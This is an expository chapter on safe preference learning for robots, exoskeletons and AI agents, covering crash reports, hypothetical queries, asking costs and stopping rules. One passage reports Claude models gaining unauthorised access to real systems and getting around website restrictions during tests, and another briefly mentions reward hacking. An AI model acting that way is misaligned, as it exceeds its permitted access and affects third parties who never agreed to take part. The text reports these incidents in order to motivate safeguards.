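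Such certainty is justified if a setting that crashes once would always crash, as Menn and colleagues assume in their formal problem. But in one of their experiments, the same starting setting failed in one run and succeeded in another. An unlucky crash could therefore rule out a good setting almost permanently. Safety-Aware LineCoSpar treats an "unsafe" label as a single noisy answer, so later trials can outweigh it more easily.

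### Crashes in simulation

Menn and colleagues first tested CrashPBO on four standard test functions and on random functions with one to eight parameters. About half of the settings in each function crashed, and the algorithm had ten trials per parameter. They compared it with plain EUBO, which learns from comparisons but receives no crash reports. They also varied what the judge compared each new trial with:

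| New trial compared with | Crashes per trial, plain EUBO | Crashes per trial, CrashPBO | Final performance, plain EUBO | Final performance, CrashPBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Previous trial | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Another new trial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Crash reports cut the crash rate by 63%, from 0.30 to 0.11, when both methods compared each new trial with the best so far. The reduction was only a third when each comparison used two new trials, because plain EUBO already crashed much less often in that setup. The differences in performance are small compared with the variation between functions, which had a standard deviation of more than 0.1.

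The tests also suited the method because a simulated trial crashed whenever its utility fell below a threshold, so every crash was also a poor performance. In reality, the best settings may lie beside dangerous ones. For example, the fastest flip may be close to one that fails. Virtual comparisons would then also lower the estimates for the best settings, and these tests do not show how much that would matter.

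Menn and colleagues included SafeOpt for comparison and gave it numerical measurements. On the random functions, where its model was correct, it rarely crashed, but it explored so little that its final performance was no better than random search's. Random search can be expected to crash in about half of its trials when half of the settings are unsafe, so SafeOpt would be much better if the trials involved a person.

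On the standard functions, where the model was not exactly right, SafeOpt crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. Menn and colleagues trace these crashes to SafeOpt's Gaussian process settings, which they had to choose by rule of thumb. They also found that SafeOpt sometimes got stuck in its initial safe region.

### Crashes on real robots

The first robot was a pendulum on a rotating arm. The controller had to swing the pendulum upright without turning the arm so far that it hit its stops, which wears out the device. A judge tuned three parameters over 20 trials with each method, first without and then with an extra weight of 5 grams. The pendulum failed to swing up in this many trials:

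| Condition | CrashPBO | Plain EUBO | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra weight | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Extra weight | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The differences are in the expected direction, but each method was run only once per condition. If CrashPBO and plain EUBO were equally likely to fail, and the trials were independent, CrashPBO would still come out ahead by at least this much (4 failures against 8) about 15% of the time.

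The table also leaves out some trials that the judge disliked. Without the weight, the judge reported eight crashes under CrashPBO: the four failures and four swings that succeeded but were too aggressive. The judge had no way to report such swings under the other methods, so we can't compare the totals, but recordings of the arm's movement show fewer extreme angles with CrashPBO. Running 20 trials took about 15 minutes with a judge and 5 minutes with random search.

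The second robot was a small quadcopter that performed backflips. Three lab members each judged 15 trials. They all started from the same settings, and the algorithm varied how long the ascent and recovery lasted. One judge ended up with a small flip, one with a round flip and one with a fast flip. Each judge saw two or three crashes, mostly near the edges of the permitted range. The median time was 75 seconds for a crashed trial and 25 seconds for a successful one, so three crashes in 15 trials would take up more than 40% of the session. As there was no comparison with another method, we don't know how many crashes the reports prevented.

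The third was a self-balancing unicycle robot that a person steered by joystick. The judge reported four crashes in 20 trials on a figure-eight course, for unstable motion, and three in 20 trials on a ramp, for turning too slowly. Slow turning is hardly dangerous, so the number of reported crashes partly reflects how demanding the judge was.

Menn and colleagues say that their judges gave consistent feedback, and leave inconsistent feedback to future work. People who work with a robot probably recognise a failure more readily than a patient in an unfamiliar device would. If a judge overlooks a danger, the algorithm records the trial as a success and adds virtual comparisons in which that trial is preferred to every crash so far, so similar settings look better than they should.

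### Why crash reports cannot guarantee safety

CrashPBO learns which settings are dangerous from crashes, so until the first crash its data contain no information about the danger of untried settings. A crash in one part of the range also reveals little about distant parts, where the algorithm may have to crash again before it learns which settings to avoid. At the simulated rate of 0.11 per trial, a session of 20 independent trials would have about a 90% chance of at least one crash.

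That may be acceptable for a quadcopter that somebody can pick up and restart. The definition of a crash excludes anything the system cannot recover from, so the method is not meant for falls that could break a wearer's bones. Engineers would have to prevent such falls with limits that apply before a trial begins. Reports could still help with gaits that are unpleasant or alarming but safe for a wearer to try once.

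Judges also can't report danger they don't notice. A person with a spinal cord injury may have so little feeling in the legs that they might not notice a fracture like those in the study of veterans with paralysis. If the gait that causes it feels comfortable, both Safety-Aware LineCoSpar and CrashPBO would learn to rank it higher. Because these methods use one utility function for comfort and danger, a sensor would need its own limit that the wearer's preference could not override.

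Starting from a good setting and searching nearby could reduce the number of bad trials. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) developed several methods of this kind in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*. One tries settings around the current one, estimates the direction in which utility rises, and steps that way. In simulations with many parameters or steep peaks, local methods often had much lower total regret than methods that searched the whole range. However, lower regret does not guarantee fewer dangerous trials, and a local search can miss a better gait elsewhere.

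Narrowing the range of settings beforehand can also exclude the ones people would prefer. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, limited the peak push of a hip exoskeleton to between 5 and 8 newton metres so that every setting would be comfortable, and they also fixed the range of timings. All eight participants ended up with a backward push on the thigh that peaked close to the earliest permitted moment, so some of them might have preferred an earlier peak.

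### Memory, fatigue and practice

Comparing each trial with the previous one demands little memory and takes only one new trial per comparison. Comparing with the best trial so far also takes only one new trial, and it had the best results in the CrashPBO simulations, but the simulated judges never forgot anything. Menn and colleagues suggest that a plot can remind a real judge of the best trial. This is plausible for a backflip, but a plot can't remind a wearer how a gait felt.

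The agent can instead repeat the best trial. Menn and colleagues allowed this for the unicycle robot because its judge found the best run hard to remember. Only 15 of the 20 trials on each task led to a decision.

The extra trials can be worthwhile. For the exoskeleton with one setting, a balanced comparison gives about $b^2d^2$ of information, where $b$ is the sharpness of the judge's choices and $d$ is the gap between the settings. If forgetting halves $b$, the comparison gives a quarter of the information. Repeating the best gait immediately before the new one takes two trials instead of one but restores the full amount, so the agent learns twice as much per trial. The wearer also loses little performance during the repeat, since it uses the best gait known so far.

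Labels may require even more memory, because to label gaits consistently, a wearer has to judge each one by the same standard as all those before it. Li and colleagues therefore expected labels to be noisier than comparisons and assumed this in their simulations. The real labels were very noisy, and Li and colleagues suggest that the wearers' experience and the order of the gaits may have contributed. With only three participants, they could not separate these causes.

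Longer trials give wearers more time to form an opinion but also more time to tire and forget. Ramella and colleagues had wearers make 12 comparisons, each between two settings tried for 20 seconds apiece with a five-second break between them. They chose this design based on a pilot study to avoid fatigue and forgetting, but did not measure either effect.

After a rest, the participants compared their preferred setting with altered versions of it. Most chose consistently, but four of the eight did not reliably prefer their own setting to versions that changed how quickly the push built up. Ramella and colleagues conclude that wearers are less sensitive to this feature. Mistakes in the original 12 comparisons could have produced the same result.

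Fatigue can also bias comparisons in one direction. If tiredness makes the second gait in a pair feel 0.5 units worse, a wearer comparing two equally good gaits prefers the first 62% of the time. With fresh pairs, the agent can randomise the order so that the bias averages out. But if it compares each new gait with the previous one, the new gait always comes second, so fatigue consistently counts against it.

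Practice has the opposite effect. If every gait feels 0.05 units better with each further trial, a new gait gains only 0.05 over the previous one but 0.5 over a gait remembered from ten trials earlier. The longer ago the wearer tried the remembered best gait, the more the comparison favours the new one, so the agent may replace a good gait with one that merely came later. Repeating the old gait removes most of this bias, because the wearer then tries both gaits with nearly the same amount of practice.

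Crash reports can become outdated in the same way. A beginner may find a long stride frightening on the first day and manage it easily a week later, but CrashPBO keeps the original report and adds another virtual comparison against that stride after every success. Tucker and colleagues list changing preferences as an open problem. An agent could give old reports less weight, but it would then sometimes propose gaits that are still dangerous. It would be safer to let the wearer decide when to retry a gait they had reported.

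## Judging behaviour before it is performed

A wearer can report that a gait is frightening only after walking in it. For some other behaviours, the judge can give an opinion before the agent acts. If the agent can roughly predict an action's outcome, it can present that outcome to the judge as a hypothetical query and perform the action only if the judge accepts it.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a learning method called ReQueST on this idea. It is meant for an agent that doesn't know how its surroundings work, what the user wants or which situations are dangerous. The agent first learns a simulator from recorded behaviour. It then composes imaginary trajectories, and the user labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe". Several neural networks, which together form a *reward model*, learn to predict these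 labels. Once the user is satisfied with the predictions, the agent starts to act, using the simulator to plan ahead and the reward model to choose between plans. Two members of the team, Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe ReQueST as the first method they know of that learns about unsafe states safely and can also handle inputs as complex as images.

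### Choosing what to imagine

A simulator can produce any number of trajectories, and most would teach the agent little. ReQueST searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the simulator and $J(\tau)$ is a measure of how useful the labels should be. A large $\lambda$ keeps the trajectory realistic, and a small one lets the agent invent unlikely events.

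Ideally, $J$ would measure how much the labels will improve the agent's later performance, but that is too hard to calculate. ReQueST uses four substitutes and composes a trajectory for each in turn. The first trajectory maximises disagreement among the neural networks. The second maximises predicted reward, which exposes *reward hacking*, where the model gives a high score to something the user would dislike. The third minimises predicted reward, to collect examples of danger, and the fourth is chosen to be unlike anything the user has labelled. Searching for the lowest reward would be irresponsible with real trials, because a person would have to experience the worst gait the agent could find.

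Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training the agent started near the goal, so it rarely came near the trap. In the test it started beside the trap. The ReQueST reward model correctly identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels from real trajectories had not learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. In a car-racing video game, ReQueST reached a peak reward of nearly 1,700, while the alternatives stayed below 1,000.

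A program supplied all the labels in these tests. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the movement rule by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so ReQueST could place the agent inside the trap without finding a route there. The result shows that labels for unvisited places are useful, but not that a learned simulator can depict such places correctly. The racing simulator was learned from random driving, which can itself be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that one simulator can serve many later tasks, so the danger arises only once, and they suggest that safe demonstrations could replace the random driving.

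When the navigation agent was tested from its training position, labels on real trajectories worked at least as well as labels on imaginary ones. In the racing game, ReQueST did better even though training and test conditions were the same, largely because the other methods seldom left the road and so had few examples of danger. Leaving out the lowest-reward trajectories hurt ReQueST more in this game than leaving out any other kind. Labels on imaginary trajectories therefore seem most useful for situations that ordinary operation rarely reaches.

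### Human judges and a learned simulator

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the test with people. In one version of their three-dimensional game, an agent had to collect three apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors explored the platform for 160 hours in total, trying not to fall, and the simulator learned from their recordings. The judging took another ten hours. For each short clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

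The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary trial and error collected all three but fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all from mistakes the contractors made as they explored.

The simulator's data took sixteen times as much labour as the judging. Hypothetical queries take little work once a good simulator exists, but a team that has to build a simulator for a single device may find that a few dozen careful trials take less work.

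Rahtz and colleagues then tested whether those falls were necessary for training the simulator. They removed every recording that contained one, trained a new simulator and collected new judgements. The agent's safety did not change significantly, probably because the contractors were told to give the lowest score as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The safe recordings contained many views from near the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away from it without simulating a fall.

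Some dangers have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where there is no intermediate state between holding the cup securely and breaking it. They suggest training the simulator on plastic cups, in the hope that it will also predict what happens to porcelain ones. An agent also cannot always keep far away from a hazard. In another version of the game, the hazards stood between the agent and the apples, and the agent touched the hazards more often when it had less room to go round them.

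Rahtz and colleagues' simulator was also too inaccurate to serve as a final safety check. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long simulations sometimes turned into patches of colour. They ended up choosing settings for the reward model by running agents in the actual game, which they say would not be possible in a real-world task. The method still relied on trials, though only after most of the learning.

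### Asking for the reason

DROPJ, a successor to ReQueST, also uses the judge's reasons. In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues objected that ReQueST keeps the user waiting, because it took more than three minutes to compose one 50-step clip on their computer. In DROPJ, the user instead drives around in the simulator for about five minutes, occasionally going off the road on purpose. The method cuts these drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The judge says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better.

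The answers set a target $\mu$ for the probability $p$ that the first clip wins under the Bradley-Terry model. If only the first clip is safe, $\mu$ is 1. If both are safe and the judge prefers the first, $\mu$ is 0.75. If both are unsafe, it is 0.5. The reward model is trained to minimise

$$-\mu\log p-(1-\mu)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=\mu$. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of about 1.1 in utility. With a target of 1, no finite lead is enough, so training keeps pushing the two clips further apart.

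The reason thus roughly indicates how much better one behaviour is, which an ordinary comparison does not. Giving a reason took the judges less than a second longer per question on average. But the rule ignores differences between two unsafe clips, so a judge cannot express that a scrape is better than a crash. A more general version with several types of hazard allows this, if the designer ranks the types by severity.

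In the racing game, a version that gave safety no extra weight earned an average of 2,423 points and spent 6.3% of its steps on grass or kerbs. With the weights above, the average score fell to 2,097, and the car spent almost no time off the road. Each figure is an average over only ten drives. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the game, giving collisions slightly less weight also made the car hit more potholes, because a collision often knocked it into one.

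No unsafe driving happened outside the simulator while the reward model was learning, but the simulator had learned from 600 recorded drives, some deliberately unsafe. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past failures or controlled accidents, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. For catastrophic dangers such as a cliff, they would record only the approach, as Rahtz and colleagues did. An exoskeleton team might record stumbles with a dummy or with a wearer in a harness.

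### Simulating pairs for comparison

Engineers who already have a good model of a system can use it to generate trajectories instead of relying on recordings. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* does this for a predictive controller whose objective is unknown. In each round, the method picks a starting state far from those it has used. It then simulates two trajectories from that state, one with the controller it has learned so far and one with a controller drawn at random from a pool. After the judge compares them, the method updates the objective and adds the new controller to the pool. Both trajectories must start from the same state because the judge might otherwise prefer the one that began closer to the target.

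The test system was three weights connected by springs. The method started with 20 labelled pairs and synthesised another 20. Its controller beat one trained on 300 pairs in 98 of 200 test runs, so the two were about equally good. Choosing 20 pairs from an existing collection worked as well, with 101 wins.

The method would need somewhat more questions with a human judge than it did in these results. The judge here was a rule that always correctly chose the trajectory that settled faster. In every round, the team also fitted the objective twice and kept the version with the shorter worst settling time, which would take further questions if only a person could assess the result. The method can also get stuck on a mediocre objective, because one member of each pair always comes from the current controller and no term rewards exploration.

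A robot can also use what people have already taught it to decide what to simulate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a knife through a kitchen. The person may carefully avoid the stove but forget to keep the knife away from people. Their method keeps its estimated weights for the features of the task that the demonstrations covered well, discards its estimates for features they left unclear, and assumes weights near zero for features that don't matter. The most informative questions are then about the unclear features, and the robot tells the judge to concentrate on these.

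To represent attention, Merker and colleagues give each feature $i$ its own factor $\beta_i$ in the choice model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,z_i\Big),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight and $z_i$ the difference between the two trajectories. If the judge ignores a feature, its $\beta_i$ is zero and the answer carries no information about its weight. In simulation, the method did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when there were few questions. In a study with human users, the better starting estimate and the explanations each helped significantly, and they helped more together. The method does depend on sorting the features correctly. If it wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, it will hardly ever ask about it.

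### What a simulation leaves out

The same formula applies to a video that doesn't show everything the judge cares about. Suppose a wearer watches two simulated gaits. Stride length is visible, but the pressure of the thigh straps is not, so $\beta_i$ is zero for pressure. A thousand such comparisons would leave the agent as uncertain about pressure as before. The information matrix would grow only in the visible directions, and the agent would need trials to learn about the others.

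The wearer may also try to guess how a gait would feel. Someone who has never walked in an exoskeleton might assume that a long, smooth stride feels pleasant and prefer it every time. Their answers would be consistent and confident but could be wrong. An experienced wearer can probably guess better, at least for gaits similar to familiar ones.

Danger is a different problem because it usually depends on the dynamics as well as on the judge's preferences. A judge who watches a simulated fall can tell the agent that falling is bad, but the agent must rely on the simulator to predict which push would cause the fall. Suppose the knee bends smoothly under pushes of up to 50 newton metres but buckles at 60, and the simulator's recordings stop at 50. The simulator will probably extend the smooth pattern and show a normal step at 65, so the judge will approve a push that would buckle the knee.

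A rejection is usually more useful than an approval. If the judge dislikes something clearly visible in the simulation, the agent can drop that behaviour without a trial, and at worst it loses a good option. An approved behaviour must still lie within the safe set before anyone tries it.

### Why a weaker question can still come first

Even when a video cannot replace a trial, the agent can use it to choose where to begin. For the exoskeleton with one setting $x$ and utility $-(x-t)^2$, suppose that the setting that looks best on video differs from the true optimum $t$ by an unknown offset with a standard deviation of 0.5. Comparing videos reveals only which setting looks best, so no number of comparisons can supply more than 4 units of information about $t$. With a judge of sharpness 1, the agent needed roughly 77 units to be confident of losing at most 0.05 in utility, so trials would still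 have to supply about 73.

But the videos make the first trials much more informative and more comfortable for the wearer. Without them, the agent might start with a pair of settings whose midpoint is 2 away from the optimum. If the settings are 1 apart, comparing them gives 0.07 units of information and lowers the wearer's utility by 8.5 over the two walks. If the videos reduce the midpoint's distance from the optimum to 0.5, a comparison with the same gap gives 0.79 units, eleven times as much, and lowers utility by 1.0.

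The agent has to include the offset in its model. If it treated 100 balanced video comparisons with a gap of 1 as trials, it would count 100 units of information and stop. The setting it chose would lose about 0.26 on average, five times the intended limit.

The videos help more when the agent knows less. If the standard deviation is 1 for the agent's estimate of $t$ and 3 for the offset, knowing the video optimum perfectly would reduce the variance of the estimate only from 1 to 0.9, so another question about videos would mostly waste the wearer's patience. Early on, when the agent's uncertainty is much larger than the offset, even a crude simulation is worth showing.

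### Asking before an agent acts

When a language model only writes replies, its behaviour is the reply, which a judge can read before it has any effect. Many models now also work as *agents*, which carry out tasks using websites and other software. Leike and Reddy's examples of unsafe states include driving a robot into a ditch and sending an embarrassing email to one's boss. A judge can easily check the email while it is still a draft, but it is hard to take back once the boss has read it.

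An agent that shows a planned purchase or message for approval is making a hypothetical query. The user can check the price and the wording, but neither the user nor the agent can predict with certainty whether the shop will deliver or how a stranger will react to the message.

Whether to ask depends partly on how easily the user can undo the action. Suppose that a question lowers the user's utility by 0.15 and that the agent's planned purchase is wrong 5% of the time. If the user can return the item, a mistake might lower utility by 1, so asking would prevent an average loss of only 0.05. If the purchase is final and a mistake lowers utility by 10, asking would prevent an average loss of 0.5. The agent should therefore ask if the purchase is final, but not if the user can return the item and would notice the mistake.

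Questions about lasting preferences have a further benefit because the agent can reuse the answers. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies this for web agents that book travel, shop and schedule meetings for the same person. In its example, asking which aeroplane seat someone likes carries a penalty of 0.15, and the answer improves each booking by 0.05. An agent that considers only the present booking will never ask, even though the answer adds 0.20 over four bookings. A controller that plans only one step ahead fails to probe for the same reason.

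Their method, Active Preference Acquisition, estimates how often each unknown preference will matter and how much it would change the agent's choices. It then subtracts the effort of answering and a charge for disclosing personal information. In the test, 180 synthetic users each had ten tasks, and the score was

$$\text{task utility} - 0.5\times\text{asking cost} - 0.25\times\text{disclosure risk}.$$

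Agents that asked nothing scored 6.29. Agents that asked everything did their tasks better but scored only 4.92. They asked an average of 13.5 questions per user, and about 73% of those questions never improved a result. The effort of answering lowered their score by 1.99, and disclosure lowered it by 0.36. Asking everything would have beaten asking nothing only if effort had counted for less than about a third as much, with the disclosure penalty unchanged. Agents that used a language model to pick the most important questions scored 5.63, which was also worse than asking nothing.

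Active Preference Acquisition scored 6.76 with fewer than four questions per user, compared with 6.66 for the best method that considered only the current task. The difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage of planning ahead grew with time. Over 20 tasks, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worthwhile only because they would be used repeatedly. The current-task method asked about 5% of these preferences, and Active Preference Acquisition asked about 80%. Among users who had such preferences, Active Preference Acquisition outscored the current-task method by 0.26.

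However, it probably asked too often. An ideal planner that knew the hidden answers and the future tasks asked about only 45% of the same preferences, and never needed to ask before the first task that used the answer. An agent can therefore wait until a preference becomes relevant, as long as it then considers later uses of the answer when deciding whether to ask.

The users, their options and the values assigned to effort and risk were all artificial, and no agent used a live website. The study measured only how well each choice suited the user, not how much harm asking a question can prevent when the action is irreversible or affects someone else.

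### Tests that reach the outside world

Developers can also test an agent in a closed environment, such as a set of imitation websites, where a bad purchase doesn't affect any real shop. But like any simulator, the imitation sites respond only in ways their designers thought of. Connecting the agent to the real web makes the test more realistic, but the agent's actions can then affect people who never agreed to take part.

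Tests sometimes affect real systems by accident. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), models made by the AI company Anthropic gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a wider group of cases. During tests and internal work, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, such as submitting a form or getting around a restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal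 evaluations.

These cases show that something called a test can still have outside effects, but not how often this happens, because the report covers selected examples. Before a test with live access, developers need the same protections as before a trial on a person, including limits that hold whatever the agent tries. For example, they could let the agent read real websites but redirect every form it submits to an imitation site.

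### Feedback from live users

A company can also learn from its users. If a user rates an answer after receiving it, or a purchase after the agent has made it, the rating comes from a real trial, even though the user may not think of it as one. Showing two draft replies side by side is much closer to a hypothetical query, because the user can ignore both.

Live feedback comes from real users with real tasks, which no simulator can match. But a quick rating mostly records a first impression, like a wearer's verdict after 19 seconds in a new setting. A traveller may give a booking top marks and find out a month later that the hotel is next to a motorway. Ratings may also miss losses to other people. If an agent sends a pushy message that gets the user a refund, the user may be delighted, but the person who received the message has no way to rate it.

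The risk also depends on how many people use the agent. Suppose a company gives an experimental agent to 10,000 of its million daily users, and each gives it one task a day. Even if the agent had completed 1,000 perfectly realistic closed tests without causing harm, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, it would harm someone about 30 times on the first day. Starting with 100 users would reduce the expected number to 0.3, and the company could check what the agent had done before giving it to more people.

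## Putting a schedule of trials together

To tune a real device, a designer has to combine safety limits, hypothetical queries, probing and a stopping rule into one procedure. A sensible order deals with harm before lost performance and asks cheap questions before expensive ones. None of the proofs described so far covers the whole procedure, so the order itself is an inference. The individual steps have different kinds of support:

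| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the unacceptable outcomes and a safe seed | Inference; the safety proofs start from a safe seed but don't supply one |
| 2. Ask hypothetical queries | Experiments in simulated games, some with human judges; inference for devices that people wear |
| 3. Run small trials near the seed | Proof, if the assumed limits on noise and on changes in safety are correct |
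| 4. Widen the range as safety evidence allows | The same proof, simulations and the treatment of one patient |
| 5. Choose pairs that inform the decision | Experiments, mostly with simulated judges |
| 6. Probe less as the remaining time shortens | Proofs for simplified problems, including one with comparisons |
| 7. Stop when no plausible answers would change the choice | Proofs and simulations for numerical feedback |

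Steps 3 to 6 form a loop that the agent repeats until the stopping rule ends it.

### Before the first trial

The designer starts by listing outcomes that no gain in comfort could justify, such as a fall or too much torque at the hip. The designer should set constraints against these rather than penalties. *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a driving simulation. A controller with penalties for bad driving worked well on an open road, but when three vehicles blocked the road, it tried to drive through them because keeping its speed outweighed the penalty. A second controller, which had the same driving rules as constraints, stopped.

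Lindner and colleagues also study when to stop asking about limits. In their problem, the agent knows how well each option performs but not whether people find it acceptable. It asks only about options that might be acceptable and would beat the best option already known to be acceptable, and it stops when none remain. The team proves that the agent's choice is then optimal with high probability. For example, if three controllers take 10, 12 and 15 minutes to reach a destination and passengers have accepted the 12-minute one, only the 10-minute one is worth asking about.

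The algorithm may try unacceptable options while it learns, so for an exoskeleton it is suited only to hypothetical queries. It also needs numerical ratings. A designer could still apply the same principle to simulated gaits by dropping any gait that would not be chosen even if the wearer found it acceptable.

### Choosing the trials

The first real trials change the familiar gait only slightly. The agent takes both gaits in every pair from the safe set, which it widens as the sensor readings allow. It looks for one of these pairs whose answer could improve the final choice.

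One measure of this is the *knowledge gradient*, the expected utility of the option the agent would choose after one more answer, minus that of the option it would choose now. It is hard to calculate for comparisons, but Wu and Gardner (2026) derived an exact formula in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, and it often did better than existing rules on benchmark problems. They also describe a case that shows its limitations.

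A simpler rule works for a short list of options. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) re-rank the alternatives after every answer, then pair the leader with the highest-ranked alternative it has not yet been compared with. They prove that when the goal is to learn the difference between two particular alternatives, comparing them directly is the most informative next question. With gaits, the re-ranking rule would also tend to spare the wearer from trying poor ones, since both gaits in a pair would usually be among the better ones.

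However, their judges say how many times better one alternative is and judge each pair only once. A wearer who only names the better gait gives much less information, so the agent would have to repeat the most important pairs.

The two gaits must also differ enough for the wearer to feel the difference. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) includes a *just-noticeable difference* in its model of the judge, who can report that two trials feel the same. If an agent makes the difference between gaits smaller than that threshold, it still disturbs the wearer slightly but learns almost nothing about which direction is better. It would do better to stop probing and use its best guess.

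### A worked example

The earlier exoskeleton example has one setting, quadratic utility and a judge of sharpness 1. Here the agent's prior for the best setting has variance 1, and the wearer will do 100 pairs of walks. The agent probes for the first 20 pairs, then uses its best guess for both walks in each of the remaining 80.

If the agent's belief has variance $V$, a pair with gap $d$ has an expected loss of

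$$2V+\frac{d^2}{2}$$

over the two walks. The pair adds at most $d^2$ to the information, which is $1/V$. The following figures count every pair at this maximum, so they are best cases:

| Schedule | Loss while probing | Variance afterwards | Loss in the remaining pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No probing | 0 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Gap of 1 for 20 pairs | 17.2 | 1/21 | 7.6 | 24.8 |
| Gap of 0.5 for 20 pairs | 17.7 | 1/6 | 26.7 | 44.4 |
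| Gap of 0.5 for 50 pairs | 28.0 | 2/27 | 7.4 | 35.4 |
| Gap of 0.5 for 10 pairs, then 1 for 10 | 19.9 | 2/27 | 11.9 | 31.8 |

Suppose a safety limit caps the gap at 0.5. During the 20 probing pairs, the wearer loses only about 0.5 units because of the cap, since the comfort of smaller gaps almost makes up for the slower learning. But each pair gives only a quarter of the information, so the agent settles on a less accurate setting, and the wearer loses about 19 more units over the remaining 80 pairs. A designer who looked only at the probing pairs would miss nearly all of this loss.

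With the cap in place, longer probing recovers part of the loss. About 50 probing pairs are best, and they reduce the total from 44.4 to 35.4. Widening the gap helps more. If the first ten pairs provide enough safety evidence to allow a gap of 1, the total falls to 31.8. Early trials can therefore be worth running for their sensor readings, even if they provide little information about comfort. The designer shouldn't lift the cap just to reduce the total, because the cap is there to prevent harm that the utility function leaves out.

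Real figures would be worse than those in the table, because the agent's first guess is typically off by about 1. At that distance, a gap of 1 gives 0.42 units of information, only about twice the 0.20 from a gap of 0.5, so the cap may do somewhat less harm than the table indicates.

### Probing less as time runs out

The example also gives a rule for when to stop probing. One more unit of information costs half a unit of utility now. It lowers the loss in each later pair by about $2V^2$. With $R$ pairs still to come, probing is worthwhile as long as $2RV^2$ is greater than one half, or

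$$V>\frac{1}{2\sqrt R}.$$

An agent with a variance of 0.1 should therefore continue probing if 80 pairs remain but stop if only 20 remain. With a gap of 1, the agent stops probing after about 17 pairs under this rule, although stopping after 20 is only 0.2 units worse.

Because the agent gives up the same amount for each unit of information at every gap, it gains nothing by narrowing the gap gradually. Information is also most useful early, when more walks remain to benefit from it. Once the midpoint is roughly right, the agent can use the widest gap that safety and comfort allow and then stop.

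An agent that probes until it reaches a fixed accuracy may stop too late or too soon, depending on how many pairs remain. As calculated earlier, it needs about 77 units of information to be 95% confident that the final setting loses at most 0.05. With 100 pairs ahead, an agent using this standard would probe for 76 of them, and its total loss would be about 48, roughly twice that of stopping after 20. With 10,000 pairs ahead, it would stop too soon, because the rule above gives a target of about 200 units.

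### Stopping with a list of options

For a list of distinct gaits, the agent can stop when it is unlikely that any rival is much better than the leader. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek calculate, for each rival, the probability that it beats the leader by more than a tolerance. They stop when these probabilities add up to 10% or less.

Suppose two rivals trail the leader by an estimated 1 and 2 units, each with a standard error of 1, and the tolerance is 0.2. If the errors are Gaussian, the probabilities that the rivals are better than the leader by more than the tolerance are 11.5% and 1.4%. Their sum, 12.9%, is too high for the agent to stop. If another comparison lowers the first standard error to 0.8 without changing the estimates, the sum falls to 8.1% and the agent stops. Adding the probabilities makes the rule cautious when several rivals are close, because cases where more than one rival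 beats the leader by that margin are counted more than once.

In simulations with a tolerance of 5%, the rule saved 11% to 36% of the additional comparisons the agent was allowed. When the rule ended a run, the loss exceeded the tolerance at most 9.5% of the time, close to the intended 10%. This accuracy depends on how well the assumed noise matches the judge's real errors.

Qin and Russo make the required evidence depend on how many people will receive the chosen treatment. Their rule divides the leading treatment's advantage over each other treatment by the standard error of that advantage, and stops the trial when half the square of the smallest result passes a threshold. For a large population of $n$ people, the main term in the threshold is $\ln n$, so going from a thousand people to a million only doubles that term.

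The smaller terms dominate when $n$ is small. With two treatments, a population of 100 and 20 trials so far, the leader would have to be more than eight standard errors ahead. A wearer with 100 walks to come would probably never see a lead that large, which fits Qin and Russo's warning that their theory is meant for large populations.

An agent can also stop too early if it considers only the next answer. Suppose the familiar gait has utility 0 and a new one has a 10% chance of being worth 2 and a 90% chance of being worth $-2$. One win for the new gait raises the chance that it is good to 45%. The agent would still choose the familiar gait, so the knowledge gradient of a single answer is zero. But a second win would raise the chance to 86%, and the agent would switch.

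The agent could try the new gait once and repeat the comparison only if the wearer prefers it. On average, this plan lowers utility by 1.64 during the trials and raises it by 0.13 for each later walk, so it is worthwhile if at least 13 walks follow. The agent should therefore stop only when no plausible *series* of answers would change the choice by enough to outweigh the utility lost in the trials.

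### When preferences change

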